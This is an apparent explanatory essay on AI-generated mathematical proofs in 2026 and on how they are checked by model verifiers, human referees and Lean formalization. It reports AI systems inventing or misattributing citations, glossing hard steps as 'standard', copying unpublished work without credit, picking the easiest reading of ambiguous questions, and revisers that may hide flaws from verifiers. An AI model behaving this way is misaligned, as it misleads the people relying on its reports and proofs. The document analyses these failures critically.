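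This estimate is rough because OpenAI used a more capable internal model and has not published what it costs to run. The true cost would be lower because a company doesn't pay its own list prices. But like the estimate for the Fermat run, this one leaves out input tokens. The agents read one another's messages as well as their own records, so the input could easily have been many times larger than the output.

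Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost at "millions of dollars", a figure consistent with the estimate. The researcher Noam Brown called the process very expensive but said such costs tend to fall as the company becomes more efficient.

The $6.5 million covers only the problem that the agents solved. The other 170 billion tokens, used on problems they didn't solve, would have cost $8.5 million at the same price. Nobody knew beforehand which problem the agents would solve, so the budget for a similar search should include the failed attempts.

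### How autonomous were the agents?

Quanta Magazine describes "autonomous AI agents" working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents worked out the mathematics. OpenAI says that even the merged prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, so by its account no person supplied a lemma or a missing idea.

People directed the search, though. They chose the problems, decided that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes the best target, moved agents to it, and had Codex merge the groups' findings. When a further trained version of the model became available during the run, they switched to it. They based each decision on what had happened so far, rather than giving a model one prompt and collecting a proof four days later.

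We can't tell how much the human decisions contributed, because OpenAI describes no comparison run without them. The model also changed, and the newer version might have solved the problem without the extra agents or the merged prompts. Some of the decisions look easy to automate. A program could move agents to whichever problem was showing progress, and Codex already did the merging when asked. Judging that a result on Euler makes Navier–Stokes more promising takes some knowledge of the field, but a model that can prove the Euler result presumably has that knowledge. It is fair to say that the agents did the mathematics autonomously, but calling the whole project autonomous is an exaggeration, because people made these decisions.

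The dispute over credit is partly about what else may have reached the agents. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on the forced approach for about a year, using Claude and Codex, before they proved blowup for the forced Euler equations on 15 August. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI concentrated on forcing after it learned of their work. He also says that OpenAI didn't answer when he asked whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions. OpenAI confirms that a rumour about the pair prompted its effort, and it acknowledges that they proved the forced Euler result first. But it says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before publication. In its announcement, OpenAI called it unlikely but not impossible that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. But Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician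 at OpenAI, denied at a press briefing that the pair's work had influenced the company, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the two approaches appear to be different, whereas Scientific American reports that only the Euler proofs differ and that the Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's. The agents could have arrived at forcing without any leak, since C and D allow a force and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method. Even so, the rumour gave OpenAI a reason to spend millions of dollars on these problems that week.

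### The Lean proof and the written proof

GPT-6 Astra wrote the proof in Lean in another 17 hours. It was less capable than the model that found the proof, but it had a complete argument to work from. A reader still has to confirm that the formal statements match C and D. This takes more care than for Fermat's Last Theorem because the formal statements depend on definitions of derivatives, smoothness and energy.

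The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but it doesn't establish that every step in the 165-page paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level example. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write in Lean an incorrect proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in its Lean version, so Lean accepted the theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

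They found milder mismatches in OpenAI's work. One lemma in the paper, about an equation on a repeating plane, states that a bound on the first m + 4 derivatives of the input gives a bound on the first m derivatives of the solution. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires a bound on the first m + 5 derivatives of the input, because it adds up an infinite series in a different way. The input has derivatives of every order, so the weaker version was evidently enough for the final theorem. The Lean code also proves a different bound on the effect of the pressure, using a different argument from the paper's.

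Bastounis and colleagues argue that OpenAI's written proof needs the same peer review as any other paper, though they don't claim it is wrong. This seems right, particularly for anyone who wants to use one of its lemmas elsewhere. The kernel has accepted the version with m + 5 derivatives, but only the written proof supports the stronger version in the paper.

Written proofs also matter because they help people understand the mathematics. Tao considers solving a famous problem only "a proxy goal" for developing mathematical understanding, and a Lean file by itself offers little of that. Understanding can lag behind checking, as it did with Buckmaster and Alpöge's forced Euler result. Lean had verified their proof by 22 August, but the AI-generated text was so bad that they called it "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics". They were still rewriting it 16 days later,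 when they released it early because of the rumours.

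## Results checked without a proof assistant: Gemini on the Erdős problems

Lean accepted the main results about fluids, so confidence in them doesn't depend on how carefully people read the papers. A proof written only in ordinary language relies entirely on readers to check it, and when a model writes hundreds of proofs, the first reader is usually the same model. In December 2025, Google DeepMind had an agent built on Gemini attempt all 700 conjectures by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős that were listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the attempt, which took about a week.

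### Generator, verifier and reviser

The agent, Aletheia, consists of three subagents that each call Gemini and work in ordinary mathematical prose. A generator writes a proof, a verifier looks for faults in it, and a reviser tries to repair them. The loop ends when the verifier approves a proof. If the agent reaches a fixed limit on attempts first, it reports no solution.

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduces Aletheia, explains why the verifier is separate from the generator. The team had noticed that Gemini could miss flaws while writing a proof but recognise them when it later saw the proof without the reasoning behind it. They suggest that training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing when it doesn't know the answer, or that the long reasoning may itself mislead the model. After several pages that argue for a false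 lemma, a sentence accepting the lemma is a likely continuation. This second effect would be similar to the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured. A verifier that reads only the finished proof avoids it, though the verifier probably shares any false beliefs that the generator has from training.

The team also compared Aletheia with Gemini Deep Think, Google's system for hard reasoning problems, using the same underlying model. Deep Think solved eight of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly, using about twice the computation. This comparison favours Aletheia because it includes only problems that Aletheia had solved. Aletheia had also found published solutions to four of the five problems that Deep Think missed, so skill at searching the literature may explain as much of the difference as the verifier does. However, *Automated Conjecture Resolution with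 Formal Verification* (2026) provides other evidence for such loops, citing a similar one that solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, far more than the same models solved without it.

### From 700 problems to four new answers

Aletheia returned answers to 212 of the 700 problems. A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly reduced these to 27 candidates, which specialists then examined in detail. They could not classify 12 of the 212 answers, for example because the question was too open-ended. The other 200 divide as follows:

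| Judgment | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but only under an unintended reading of the question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, with a solution already in the literature | 9 | 4.5% |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 | 2% |

Many of the unintended readings came from ambiguous terms. For instance, a convolution combines two functions f and g by adding up products f(a)g(b). An additive convolution at 6 uses the pairs of positive integers a and b that add up to 6, while a Dirichlet convolution uses the pairs that multiply to 6. If f and g are both 1 everywhere, the first gives 5 and the second gives 4. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but nobody had given Aletheia that page. When a question was ambiguous, the agent also tended to choose the reading that was easiest to answer, even if an expert would have seen at once that Erdős couldn't have meant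 it.

Some of the problems were misstated. Aletheia found a correct, nontrivial solution to problem 75 as the website stated it. The website had copied the statement accurately from a paper by Erdős, but outside experts realised that Erdős had made a mistake when he wrote it down. A Lean proof of the printed statement would also have been a proof of the wrong problem.

For five of the nine problems with known solutions, Aletheia found the solution in the literature. For the other four it produced its own proof, and people later found an earlier one. Problem 397 is nearly identical to a question from a 2012 exam for selecting China's Olympiad team. A passing remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, although its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. The team searched Aletheia's reasoning for signs of copying and found none, but the model could have learned a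 solution during training, which the team calls "subconscious plagiarism".

Checking the literature and the intended meaning of the problems took longer than checking the mathematics. At one point the team counted nine new solutions. An earlier version of the study reported five, and the latest version reports four. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) repeats the figure of five. Feng and colleagues say the count fell each time because earlier work was found, not because of mathematical errors.

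The remaining four are modest. One of them, problem 652, concerns the number of different distances from each of n points in the plane to the others. In some arrangements, this number is below a fixed multiple of √n for several points, and Erdős asked whether that multiple has to grow without limit as the number of such points increases. Aletheia's answer follows immediately from published results. The team's experts thought that none of the four would make a research paper by itself and that some were at the level of student exercises. They rated problem 1051 highest, and people working with AI later extended its solution into a full paper.

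### How often the verifier was wrong

More than two thirds of the answers that the verifier approved were wrong, not counting the 12 unclear ones. Its false-acceptance rate per problem, meaning the share of wrong answers that it approved, is harder to work out because nobody graded the attempts on the other 488 problems. If all of those were wrong, the verifier approved 137 of 625 wrong answers (137 + 488), or about 22%. Any correct proofs among the 488 would reduce the number of wrong answers and raise the rate, so it was at least about 22%.

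A verifier with this error rate can be useful or nearly useless, depending on what share of the answers it receives are right. Suppose it approves 90% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. If 70 of 700 answers are right, it approves 63 right answers and 139 wrong ones, almost exactly what happened with the Erdős problems. If half of the 700 are right, it approves 315 right answers and 77 wrong ones, so 80% of the approved answers are right.

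Aletheia's results on easier problems fit this pattern. On Google's internal set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the questions, and more than 82% of those answers were right. On a set of 30 Olympiad-style problems, it answered 29 and scored 98.3% on those 29. The 90% figure is only illustrative, because nobody graded the attempts that the verifier rejected. The easier tests also used different versions of Gemini, so they can't confirm the exact rates.

 

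The loop gives a wrong proof several chances to pass. If a verifier approves 5% of wrong drafts and checks five wrong drafts of a proof, the chance that it approves at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The reviser also works from the verifier's objections, so a later draft may hide a flaw instead of repairing it.

Human graders can also be inconsistent. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original proof for problem 1051. Four accepted it, and the fifth rejected it because an important step said only that "standard comparison theorems" implied the result. A Lean proof would have had to include the missing step. The graders still disagreed after discussing the proof, so the team published one from another run.

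### What more reviewers can add

Using several verifiers helps if they make different mistakes. If an answer needed approval from three independent verifiers, each with the error rates above, about 1% of wrong answers and 73% of right ones would pass. Out of 70 right and 630 wrong answers, they would approve about 51 right and 7 wrong, so 88% of the approved answers would be right, compared with 31% for a single verifier.

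Copies of one model are unlikely to be that independent, because they can all miss the same error, such as a false citation. Without web search, Google's model sometimes invented papers. After training in the use of search, it usually cited real papers but still misreported their contents. In one proof it attributed a "classical result" about prime factors to a real 1976 paper by Galambos that doesn't contain the result. Ten copies of a reviewer that finds the claim plausible and doesn't open the paper will all approve it.

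It therefore makes sense to give reviewers different jobs, as Claude's main agent did in the search on the zeta function, such as opening every cited paper or looking for counterexamples. Re-proving a statement from scratch, which Claude's agents also did, makes the statement more credible, though the first proof may still have a gap. If the attempt fails, the statement may simply be hard to prove. A re-proof also can't reveal that the statement is based on a misreading of the question.

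Errors by reviewers matter more when other work builds on what they approve. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Danus and Ansatz, that store intermediate claims in a shared graph once a language model has reviewed them. Prove2Me has a similar graph but uses Lean to check the proofs.

Developers can also train a model specifically to review proofs, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). Experts scored a collection of proofs, and training rewarded the reviewing model, or verifier, for matching their scores. The verifier could still score a bad proof correctly but invent the fault, so DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real. DeepSeek then used the verifier to train the model that writes the proofs. With many rounds of checking and revision, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates.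 But competition proofs are short and need no research literature, so this result is little evidence that the system can catch false citations or misread questions.

### First Proof

The Erdős problems are a poor test of originality because an old paper may already contain a solution that nobody has noticed. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians tried to avoid this with *First Proof* (2026), a set of ten questions from their own research. They had already answered the questions but had posted the answers online only in encrypted form. Anyone could try the questions for a week before the group released the solutions.

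The group did not grade the submissions or verify how much help people had given the models, so the results depended on informal discussion. Aletheia solved six of the ten, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*. OpenAI at first thought its model's answer to the second question was probably right, but concluded it was wrong after the organisers commented and other mathematicians analysed it further.

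Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the systems themselves for *First Proof Second Batch*. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic scaffolds that call public models. Each system had 24 hours to answer ten new questions without human help. About 30 expert referees graded the 39 solutions, with two or three reading each one. The solutions carried random animal names so the referees didn't know which system had written them. The referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected.

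Seven of the ten questions received at least one solution in the top two categories. One solution, to a question about equations with random terms, took a different approach from the human proof and impressed the referees. On a question in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress.

The referees often found that a solution covered the routine parts in detail but the hardest step only briefly. Some solutions justified that step only by appeal to "standard arguments", and others cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. Reviewers can easily miss this fault because most of the proof is correct and the careful routine work makes the rest look trustworthy.

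Systems also borrowed from published work without credit when the questions were unpublished. Three systems solved the second question by adapting the proof of a similar result from an earlier paper by the question's author. Several solutions copied that paper's terms and even its labels without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they would have flagged a human submission like this for plagiarism.

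*ProofCouncil* (2026) describes one of the academic scaffolds, which adds extra checking. The scaffold answered nine questions at about $350 each, and six of its answers passed. A technical fault prevented it from answering one more. When ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was given a single query for each of the same nine questions, four of its answers passed, at about $12 per question. The scaffold therefore solved two more questions for about $3,000 more in total, but with only nine questions, a difference of two could easily be luck.

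### A calculation to nine loops

A long calculation can be easier to check than a long proof, because its result may have to satisfy known conditions. In August 2026 Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former physicist, challenged AI companies to solve a problem from theoretical physics. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), his guest post for Anthropic, explains that he wanted a problem that seemed hard because it required so much computation rather than because nobody knew a method.

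The problem concerned a scattering amplitude, which physicists use to calculate how likely a particle collision is to have a given outcome. They approximate it by adding corrections called loops, each much harder to compute than the one before. The task was to find the nine-loop correction for six gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, in a simplified theory called planar N = 4 super-Yang–Mills. The theory doesn't describe the real world, but physicists use it to develop methods. Lance Dixon's group had computed three loops in 2011 and reached eight by 2023. Dixon and Li (2026) explain in *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory* that the eight-loop result used a relation between this amplitude and another quantity.

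Claude used a method that physicists call the bootstrap. *Six-Gluon Amplitudes in Planar N=4 Super-Yang-Mills Theory at Six and Seven Loops* (2019) describes it as starting with a space of possible functions and finding the amplitude by matching its symmetries and predicted behaviour in special cases.

A much smaller example works the same way. Suppose that f(x) = a + bx + cx², that f(x) = f(1 − x) for every x, and that f(0) = 0 and f(1/2) = 1. The symmetry requires c = −b, f(0) = 0 gives a = 0, and f(1/2) = 1 then gives b = 4, so f(x) = 4x − 4x². If theory also predicts a slope of 4 at x = 0, that prediction can serve as a check because it wasn't used to find the function. A mistake in the algebra would probably give a different slope.

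The Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* describes the run in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026). Two physicists at Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5.1, a public model, a one-sentence description of the problem and afterwards asked only for progress reports every few hours. Over several days, Claude computed the result in two independent ways, each costing $1,000 to $2,000. The two calculations agreed on all of the more than 100,000 non-zero coefficients, and Dixon independently verified the result.

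Such agreement is strong evidence against slips in the calculation, because two separate routes are very unlikely to produce the same wrong numbers by accident. It is weaker evidence against errors that both routes share. For example, both could start from a space of functions that was too small and agree on a wrong answer. Predictions about special cases help catch shared errors if the calculation hasn't already used them to determine the coefficients. Other physicists can also compare the result with a separate nine-loop data set, and *Antipodal Self-Duality for Generalized Fishnets from Integrability* (2026) cites both.

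There is less evidence about how independently Claude worked. Von Hippel writes on his own blog, in *It Got to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026), that he has not seen the logs but had no reason to doubt Anthropic's account. Anthropic paid him for the guest post but, he says, did not change its message. He also notes that the calculation followed a "clear recipe" from earlier papers, and that another group got most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI.

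### What newer models have changed

The Erdős study's error rates are a poor guide to current models because it used a model from 2025, and Google had a substantially stronger one by January 2026. Newer models have also made it easier to do without model reviewers. In February, Feng and colleagues considered Lean of limited use for such problems because so little of the research literature had been formalized in it. But *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in January GPT-5.2 Pro had already solved several Erdős problems, and that Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, then formalized the proofs. On 1 August OpenAI released results on ten open problems, all with Lean proofs. By mid-August, Claude's agents had themselves formalized the background that was missing for Fermat's Last Theorem.

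A short program can check some new results without Lean or a reviewer. The *Notes* also mention a Hadamard matrix of order 668, the smallest size for which none had been known. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two different rows, multiplied entry by entry and added up, give 0. The rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) form the smallest interesting example, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. For order 668, the program has to check 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes a computer very little time, however the matrix was found.

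Better models and formal proofs don't establish whether a solution is new or answers the intended question. Aristotle also formalized a solution to problem 397, but people had to search old competition problems to discover that the problem was on the 2012 exam.

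## OpenAI's release of 722 papers: does the code state the theorem?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all written by an unreleased internal model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result, so most of these runs were far smaller than the one on Navier–Stokes. The model had tried about 4,000 problems. By OpenAI's count, it fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%.

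OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day over a sign error, and 14 others needed repairs. None of the three had come with Lean code. But Lean code doesn't guarantee that a paper's stated result is correct, because for some papers the code proves a different theorem from the one in the title.

### How much of the release has a formal proof

Published counts of the formal proofs differ. In his post on Xena, Buzzard writes that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, which would be about 325 papers. Later in the post he counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and says that the code for around 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of results have a complete Lean proof, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives about a third.

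Some of the disagreement probably comes from counting different things. Several papers can belong to one problem, and "some Lean code" is a looser description than "a complete Lean proof". Subtracting Buzzard's 38 from his 290 leaves 252, or 35% of 722, which is close to Quanta's third, though Quanta doesn't explain its figure. OpenAI also promised to add formalizations as it obtained them, so the date of a count matters. If each of Buzzard's 290 theorems stands for one paper, the 719 remaining papers divide roughly like this:

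| Standing of the main theorem | Papers |
|---|---|
| The Lean code states and proves it | about 250 |
| The Lean code proves only other results from the paper | about 40 |
| It has only an informal proof | about 430 (or 395, if 45% have code) |

The first row is still provisional. Buzzard stresses that nobody has systematically tested these repositories, although he has no reason to expect the tests to fail. Aryal (2026) compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects for *Studying proof data with proof theory* to measure the structure of their proofs, but compiling a project doesn't show that it states the intended theorems.

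Paper 194 belongs in the second row. It claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which has been open since 1960. The conjecture concerns multiplicity, a whole number that measures how far a point is from being smooth. On the curve y² = x³, the sharp tip at the origin has multiplicity 2, while every point on a straight line has multiplicity 1. The conjecture says that under a flat map (a standard kind of well-behaved map), a point's multiplicity is at least that of the point it maps to. For example, projecting the curve onto the x-axis is a flat map that takes the tip, with multiplicity 2, to a point with multiplicity 1.

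The paper claims this for all dimensions and without restrictions on the number systems involved. Buzzard compared the Lean code with the paper and found that the code's headline theorem is the paper's Corollary 5.4. He calls the corollary an impressive achievement, but the conjecture itself has only the informal proof. The Lean code would still compile if there were an error in the steps from the corollary to the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorem. Buzzard has the impression that the company published while some formalizations were unfinished and included what it had. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for the paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a conjecture in topology, also does not cover the main theorem.

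OpenAI warns about the papers in the third row. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a reader's guide to the computer science and combinatorics papers, quotes the repository's statement that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Some of these papers also depend on one another. One proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, but it relies on two other results from the release that nobody had confirmed. If each of the three proofs had an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 73%.

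*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) is the broadest later audit and covers 38 of the most prominent problems. Claude Fable 5.1 read the papers and Lean files for each problem. It found a formal proof of the main theorem for 19 problems, formal proofs of only companion results for five, and no formal proof for 14. It judged 17 of the 19 formal statements faithful. It had checked only a special case of one of the remaining two and had not inspected the other. Xie compiled none of the code and warns that the labels are not up to date, since the repository later linked a formal proof of the main theorem for one of the five problems labelled as having only companion results.

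Avigad, Buzzard and five other formalization experts are more critical, writing in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that many of the pairs of informal and formal texts "diverge in subtle or significant ways". They give no count, and a divergence in a lemma could leave the main statement intact, as it did in the Navier–Stokes paper. Famous problems may also have been formalized more carefully than the rest. So both accounts can be right, but an AI's reading of 19 chosen statements is weak evidence about the other 230 or so.

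### How a proved theorem can mean something else

Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem is a single line of Lean:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The symbol `∀` means "for all", `ℕ` is the natural numbers, and the arrow means "if … then". Excluding the case in which a, b and c are all 0 would not repair the statement, because it also fails when a = 0 and b = c = 1. The repair is to add the missing conditions:

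```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

There is no need to require c > 0, because a sum of two positive powers can't equal 0. This version is faithful.

The kernel would reject any proof of Buzzard's version, but it can't catch a condition that makes the statement too weak. Suppose someone writes `a ≥ c` instead of `a > 0`:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, a ≥ c → b > 0 → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
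```

Now aⁿ is at least cⁿ and bⁿ is at least 1, so the left side is always larger. The theorem is true and can be proved in a line or two, but it has no bearing on Fermat's problem. Mathematicians call a statement vacuous if no numbers can satisfy its conditions, for example because they require both n ≥ 3 and n < 3. Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion from such conditions.

A contradiction is harder to notice in a large project, where the conditions can lie several definitions deep. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from FormalSLT, a library on the theory of machine learning. One of its theorems concerns a sequence of random quantities, such as a gambler's winnings on successive tosses of a fair coin. The theorem should assume that the gambler knows the winnings from each toss once the coin has landed, and that their expected value before the toss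 is zero. An earlier version of the code was off by one step and required the winnings to be known before the toss. The expected value of a known quantity is the quantity itself, so the second assumption forced all the winnings to be zero. The theorem was correct, but only for a gambler who never wins or loses anything. The repair changed one index in a definition, from k to k + 1.

The effect of leaving out a condition depends on what kind of statement it is left out of. If you drop the word "prime" from "every prime above 2 is odd", the result is false and can't be proved. If you drop it from "there is an even prime", the result is "there is an even number", which is true but trivial. A paper in OpenAI's release requires an object called a simplicial complex to be two-dimensional, and OpenAI acknowledges in its notes on the code that the Lean version omits this requirement. A reader therefore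 has to find out whether the theorem is about all such complexes or claims that one exists, because the omission makes an existence claim easier to prove.

Definitions can also contain conventions that the informal text doesn't share. In Lean, any number divided by 0 is 0. A theorem that f(x)/g(x) is never greater than 1 therefore holds automatically wherever g(x) = 0, although on paper the ratio has no value there.

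### Statements that take thousands of lines

The length of a formal statement has little to do with how hard the theorem is to prove. Another paper in the release proves that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, a striking result that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis superseded in November. Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. People have already reviewed Mathlib's definitions, so a reader only has to check those nine lines.

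If Mathlib lacks the definitions a theorem needs, someone has to write them, and a reader must check them too. The Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, can be stated informally in a sentence. According to Buzzard, a proposed Lean version relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib because Mathlib doesn't define some of the objects in that sentence.

The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, poses a similar problem. The theorem states that each finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. In November the company Axiom announced a formal proof. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. About 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions that the theorem's meaning depends on, including those of the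 sporadic groups, most of which are not in Mathlib.

Independent experts told Quanta Magazine that they were satisfied with Axiom's formalizations. A day later, Buzzard wrote on Xena that he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the strongest evidence by far that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

That evidence is better than it sounds, but it can reveal only what a definition leaves out, not what it wrongly includes. Take the statement that every prime below 10 is 2, 3, 5 or 7. Leaving out 7 makes the statement false, so no proof will compile, but adding 9 to the list keeps it true and the proof still works. Similarly, a definition that left out a sporadic group would make the classification unprovable, while one that let in extra groups could pass unnoticed, unless the theorem also says that everything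 on the list is simple and finite. There is no such evidence for the Hodge conjecture, because nobody has a proof to test the statement with.

### Audited cores and read-back

Prove2Me, the platform behind the Fermat formalization, limits how much people have to read in its public projects. A person checks the main theorem, the definitions it uses and a list of milestone lemmas, and has to confirm each statement with a separate click. Agents may then add any number of lemmas that no person reads. As in the Fermat run, a misworded lemma can waste effort but can't change the meaning of the main theorem.

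Software can help find the part worth reading. Qiu and colleagues cite a formalization of Brownian motion, the mathematics of random movement, whose main theorem depends on 227 pieces of code. A tool called Lean Compass selects 14 of them for a person to check. But this approach can't shorten the definitions, and 5,600 lines would still be a lot for a volunteer to read.

Reading the core also normally requires knowing Lean, so Prove2Me uses what Chen and colleagues call read-back. An agent translates the Lean statement and its definitions into ordinary mathematics. It does not see the paper they came from, because an agent that knew the intended theorem might describe that theorem instead of the code. A person then compares the translation with the original theorem.

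Their example comes from Erdős problem 390, which concerns ways to write n! as a product of different whole numbers larger than n. For n = 5, the factorial is 120, which is 10 × 12, so factors up to 12 are enough. The other numbers from 6 to 12 are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 11, and their product is 33,264, which equals 12!/(5!)². The lemma generalizes this example. For n < M, some set of numbers from n + 1 to M has the product n! exactly when some set from the same range has the product M!/(n!)².

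The read-back for this lemma is much more explicit than a paper would be. It notes that the Lean statement doesn't require the two sets to be complements of each other, that either may be empty, and that n = 0 is allowed. The person then has to decide whether any of this matters. Here it doesn't, because the complement of a set of one kind is always a set of the other kind. But for Buzzard's false version of Fermat, a note that a, b and c may be 0 would make the mistake obvious.

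Read-back still depends on an agent translating correctly and a person noticing the differences. The agent could recognise a famous theorem from the names in the code and describe that theorem rather than what the code states. The person doesn't need to know Lean but does need to know the mathematics.

*PaperFormalizer* (2026) instead has a paper's author do the checking. It displays each condition of the Lean theorem next to the matching assumption in the paper and marks any condition the paper does not state. Authors are well placed to know what they meant, but this advantage disappears when a model wrote the paper.

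### Automated judges and the 43% figure

Models can also make the comparison. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) has a model check whether the Lean statement implies the textbook's and whether the textbook's implies the Lean statement. If both hold, the Lean statement is faithful. If only the first holds, it is stronger than the textbook's, which the audit accepts. If the first fails, the audit counts the statement as different. Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem would pass as stronger, since it implies the real theorem, but this does no harm because a false statement has no proof. Qiu and colleagues count a stronger statement as a mismatch, so faithfulness rates from different audits are hard to compare.

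*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying rate, with only about 43% of proved statements found faithful. A small model with 7 billion parameters wrote 32 solutions to each of 378 competition-style problems with short answers. A second model of the same size translated up to four of the most common answers per problem into Lean, and a program searched for proofs. This produced 314 proved statements, covering 28% of the problems.

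An automated check sorted these statements by type, and one person examined a sample of 45:

| Type of proved statement | Share | Faithful in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| A true arithmetic identity | 40.1% | 6 of 6 |
| Another true claim, such as that some number exists | 33.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A trivial identity, X = X | 22.9% | none |
| Apparently false | 2.5% | the check was mistaken |

For a problem whose answer was 129, one Lean statement was that some number n satisfies n > 125 and n = 129. It would still be true with 130 in place of 129, so the proof does not support the answer. The 43% estimate is roughly the share of arithmetic identities plus the few statements that the check wrongly marked as false.

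With so few examples of each type, the estimate is rough. Six out of six is compatible with a true rate as low as about 60%, and none out of six with a rate as high as about 40%, so the overall figure could plausibly be between a quarter and a little over a half. The estimate also comes from small models that could write an irrelevant statement and have it count as a success. Chen and colleagues cite the figure as evidence that automated checks of faithfulness are unreliable, but the automated check in this study only tested whether a statement was true and non-trivial. The study demonstrates well that a proof may be worthless as evidence for an answer, but it can't be used to estimate what share of OpenAI's formal statements are faithful.

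Tests of actual judges give better results. The benchmark by Qiu and colleagues contains 197 statements from 18 real Lean projects, 110 of them unfaithful. The best of six models, GPT-6.1 Sol, classified 82.7% correctly and misclassified 34. That score may be too high, because another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, supplied the reference answers, and a person reviewed only those it was unsure about. An error that both models made would therefore count as a correct answer. The benchmark also leaves out OpenAI's own repository, because it has no development history to draw on.

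A judge can reject a faithful statement, which only wastes time, or accept an unfaithful one, which lets an error through. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), people reviewed one judge's decisions and found that nearly everything it accepted was faithful, but so were 16 of the 74 statements it had rejected. In *FormalEvolve* (2026), people examined 50 accepted statements from each of three methods and found only 42 or 43 of them fully faithful. If that rate applied to the roughly 250 main theorems in OpenAI's release, a judge could approve all of them and about 38 would still not be fully faithful. The number may well be lower, because a much stronger model wrote the release.

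Judges seem most useful as a second check on human work. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people formalized and reviewed 50 statements from a leading mathematics journal, then Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol looked for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 formalizations. In seven other cases, the journal's statement was false as printed, usually because it lacked a trivial assumption, so a word-for-word translation would have been false too. People reviewed the findings and fixed the errors before publishing the dataset, and nobody has reported another since.

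## Faults in Lean's proof checker and the response to them

In July 2026 a disproof of the Collatz conjecture exploited a soundness bug in Lean's kernel, so Lean accepted it even though it was invalid. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Extensive testing had found no exception. Ramana Kumar produced the disproof with the help of AI and published it on 25 July. It contained no `sorry`, and a recent version of nanoda, the independent checker used on the Fermat proof, also accepted it.

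One such bug can make every statement provable. If the kernel accepts a proof of 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by x − y gives 0 = x − y, so any two numbers are equal. Every other statement also follows from 0 = 1 by the rules of logic. How far Lean's acceptance of a proof can be trusted therefore depends on how hard these bugs are to trigger and on what other checks the proof has passed.

### The Collatz bug

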